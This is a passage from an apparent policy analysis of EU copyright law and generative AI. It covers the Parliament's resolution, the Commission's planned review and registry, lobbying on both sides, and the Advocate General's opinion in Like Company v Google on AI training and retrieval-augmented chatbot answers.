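- It should propose ways for AI companies to compensate news publishers when their services divert readers and revenue.

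MEPs opposed a global licence that would let providers train on everything for a flat fee. Such a licence would give creators some income but take away their right to refuse.

The resolution also uses the language of AI safety. MEPs warn of "an existential risk to European society and democracy" if AI-generated content replaces human work and makes it harder to distinguish truth from falsehood. They add that the AI Act can't be complete without strong protection of copyright. As in the authors' call of April 2023, the danger they describe differs from those that most concern safety organisations.

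### The Commission's review

In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission promised to review the 2019 directive, including the text and data mining exception, and to consider whether rightsholders need more help to obtain information, license their work and enforce their rights. It did not commit to the presumption or to itemised lists. Instead, it pointed to the existing template and said the AI Office would check whether companies' summaries conform to it.

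The Commission is studying a registry that would extend the opt-out to copies of a work taken from sites where the rightsholder doesn't control robots.txt. The registry would recognise works by digital fingerprints, which software calculates from the content of a file. A songwriter would register a recording once, and a developer could compare the files in its dataset with the registry.

In May the Commission asked for evidence on licensing, access to information about training data, deepfakes and piracy. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a targeted legislative proposal could follow in early 2027. *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a legal analysis on a blog from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, took this as formal confirmation that the Commission was planning new legislation. The Commission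 opened a further public consultation on 29 September.

Both sides used the review to raise old arguments again. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German alliance that had asked Chancellor Scholz in 2024 to approve the AI Act, submitted its views on what the new law should contain. In October more than 150 book publishers asked the EU to make developers disclose the works they train on, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026).

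On the other side, Meta funded *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The brief defends the present opt-out as a workable compromise and treats a presumption of use as a major barrier to AI development. Biga argues that creators would keep some protection even under very permissive rules on training, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. That protects an author whose book a model reproduces, but not a translator who loses work to a model that learned from many translations and copies none of them. Biga does agree with rightsholders that opt-outs need clear criteria and standard machine-readable formats.

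Rightsholders who supported the AI Act in 2024 were also defending its duties on the most capable models, set out in Article 55. A separate copyright law would contain no such duties, so rightsholders could win or lose the current campaign without affecting Article 55, unless legislators chose to put stronger disclosure rules in the AI Act and reopened other parts of it at the same time.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

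The Court of Justice may change what the new law needs to do in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI and copyright. According to Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the case began when a user asked Google's chatbot to summarize an article on a Hungarian news site about a singer's plan to introduce dolphins into Lake Balaton. The chatbot's detailed answer included information from the publisher's work.

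In the opinion of 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar considered the model's training separately from the chatbot's answer. Training involves copying protected works, but in Szpunar's view the text and data mining exception generally covers it. Szpunar also tested this reading against an international rule that copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Szpunar concluded that the rule does not require a narrower reading, which is a setback for rightsholders who argue that AI models compete with the works they were trained on.

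The chatbot's answer raises different questions because it is produced by retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant pages and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Szpunar considers this an online use of a press publication, so the special right of press publishers can apply. Whether the publisher's permission is needed depends on factors such as what the system copies and how much of the article reaches the user. He did not regard the use in this case as obviously free.

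The distinction also affects evidence. Although there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them in its answers. A publisher can save an answer and compare it with the original article without a training summary, an itemised list or the AI Office's help. Press publishers may therefore come to depend less on Article 53 than novelists and musicians, who don't have the same special right.

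The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which has yet to rule. A judgment was not expected until 2027, according to Mondaq's *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (July 2025). The Commission may propose its new law at about the same time.

If the judges agree with Szpunar about training, better disclosure will mainly help rightsholders who opted out in time, or whose work a company copied unlawfully from a source such as a pirate site. A novelist who hadn't opted out could learn that a company had trained a model on their book and still have no claim to payment. To change that, legislators would have to narrow the exception or add a right to remuneration.

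They have more support among governments than in 2023. Two weeks after the opinion, Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).
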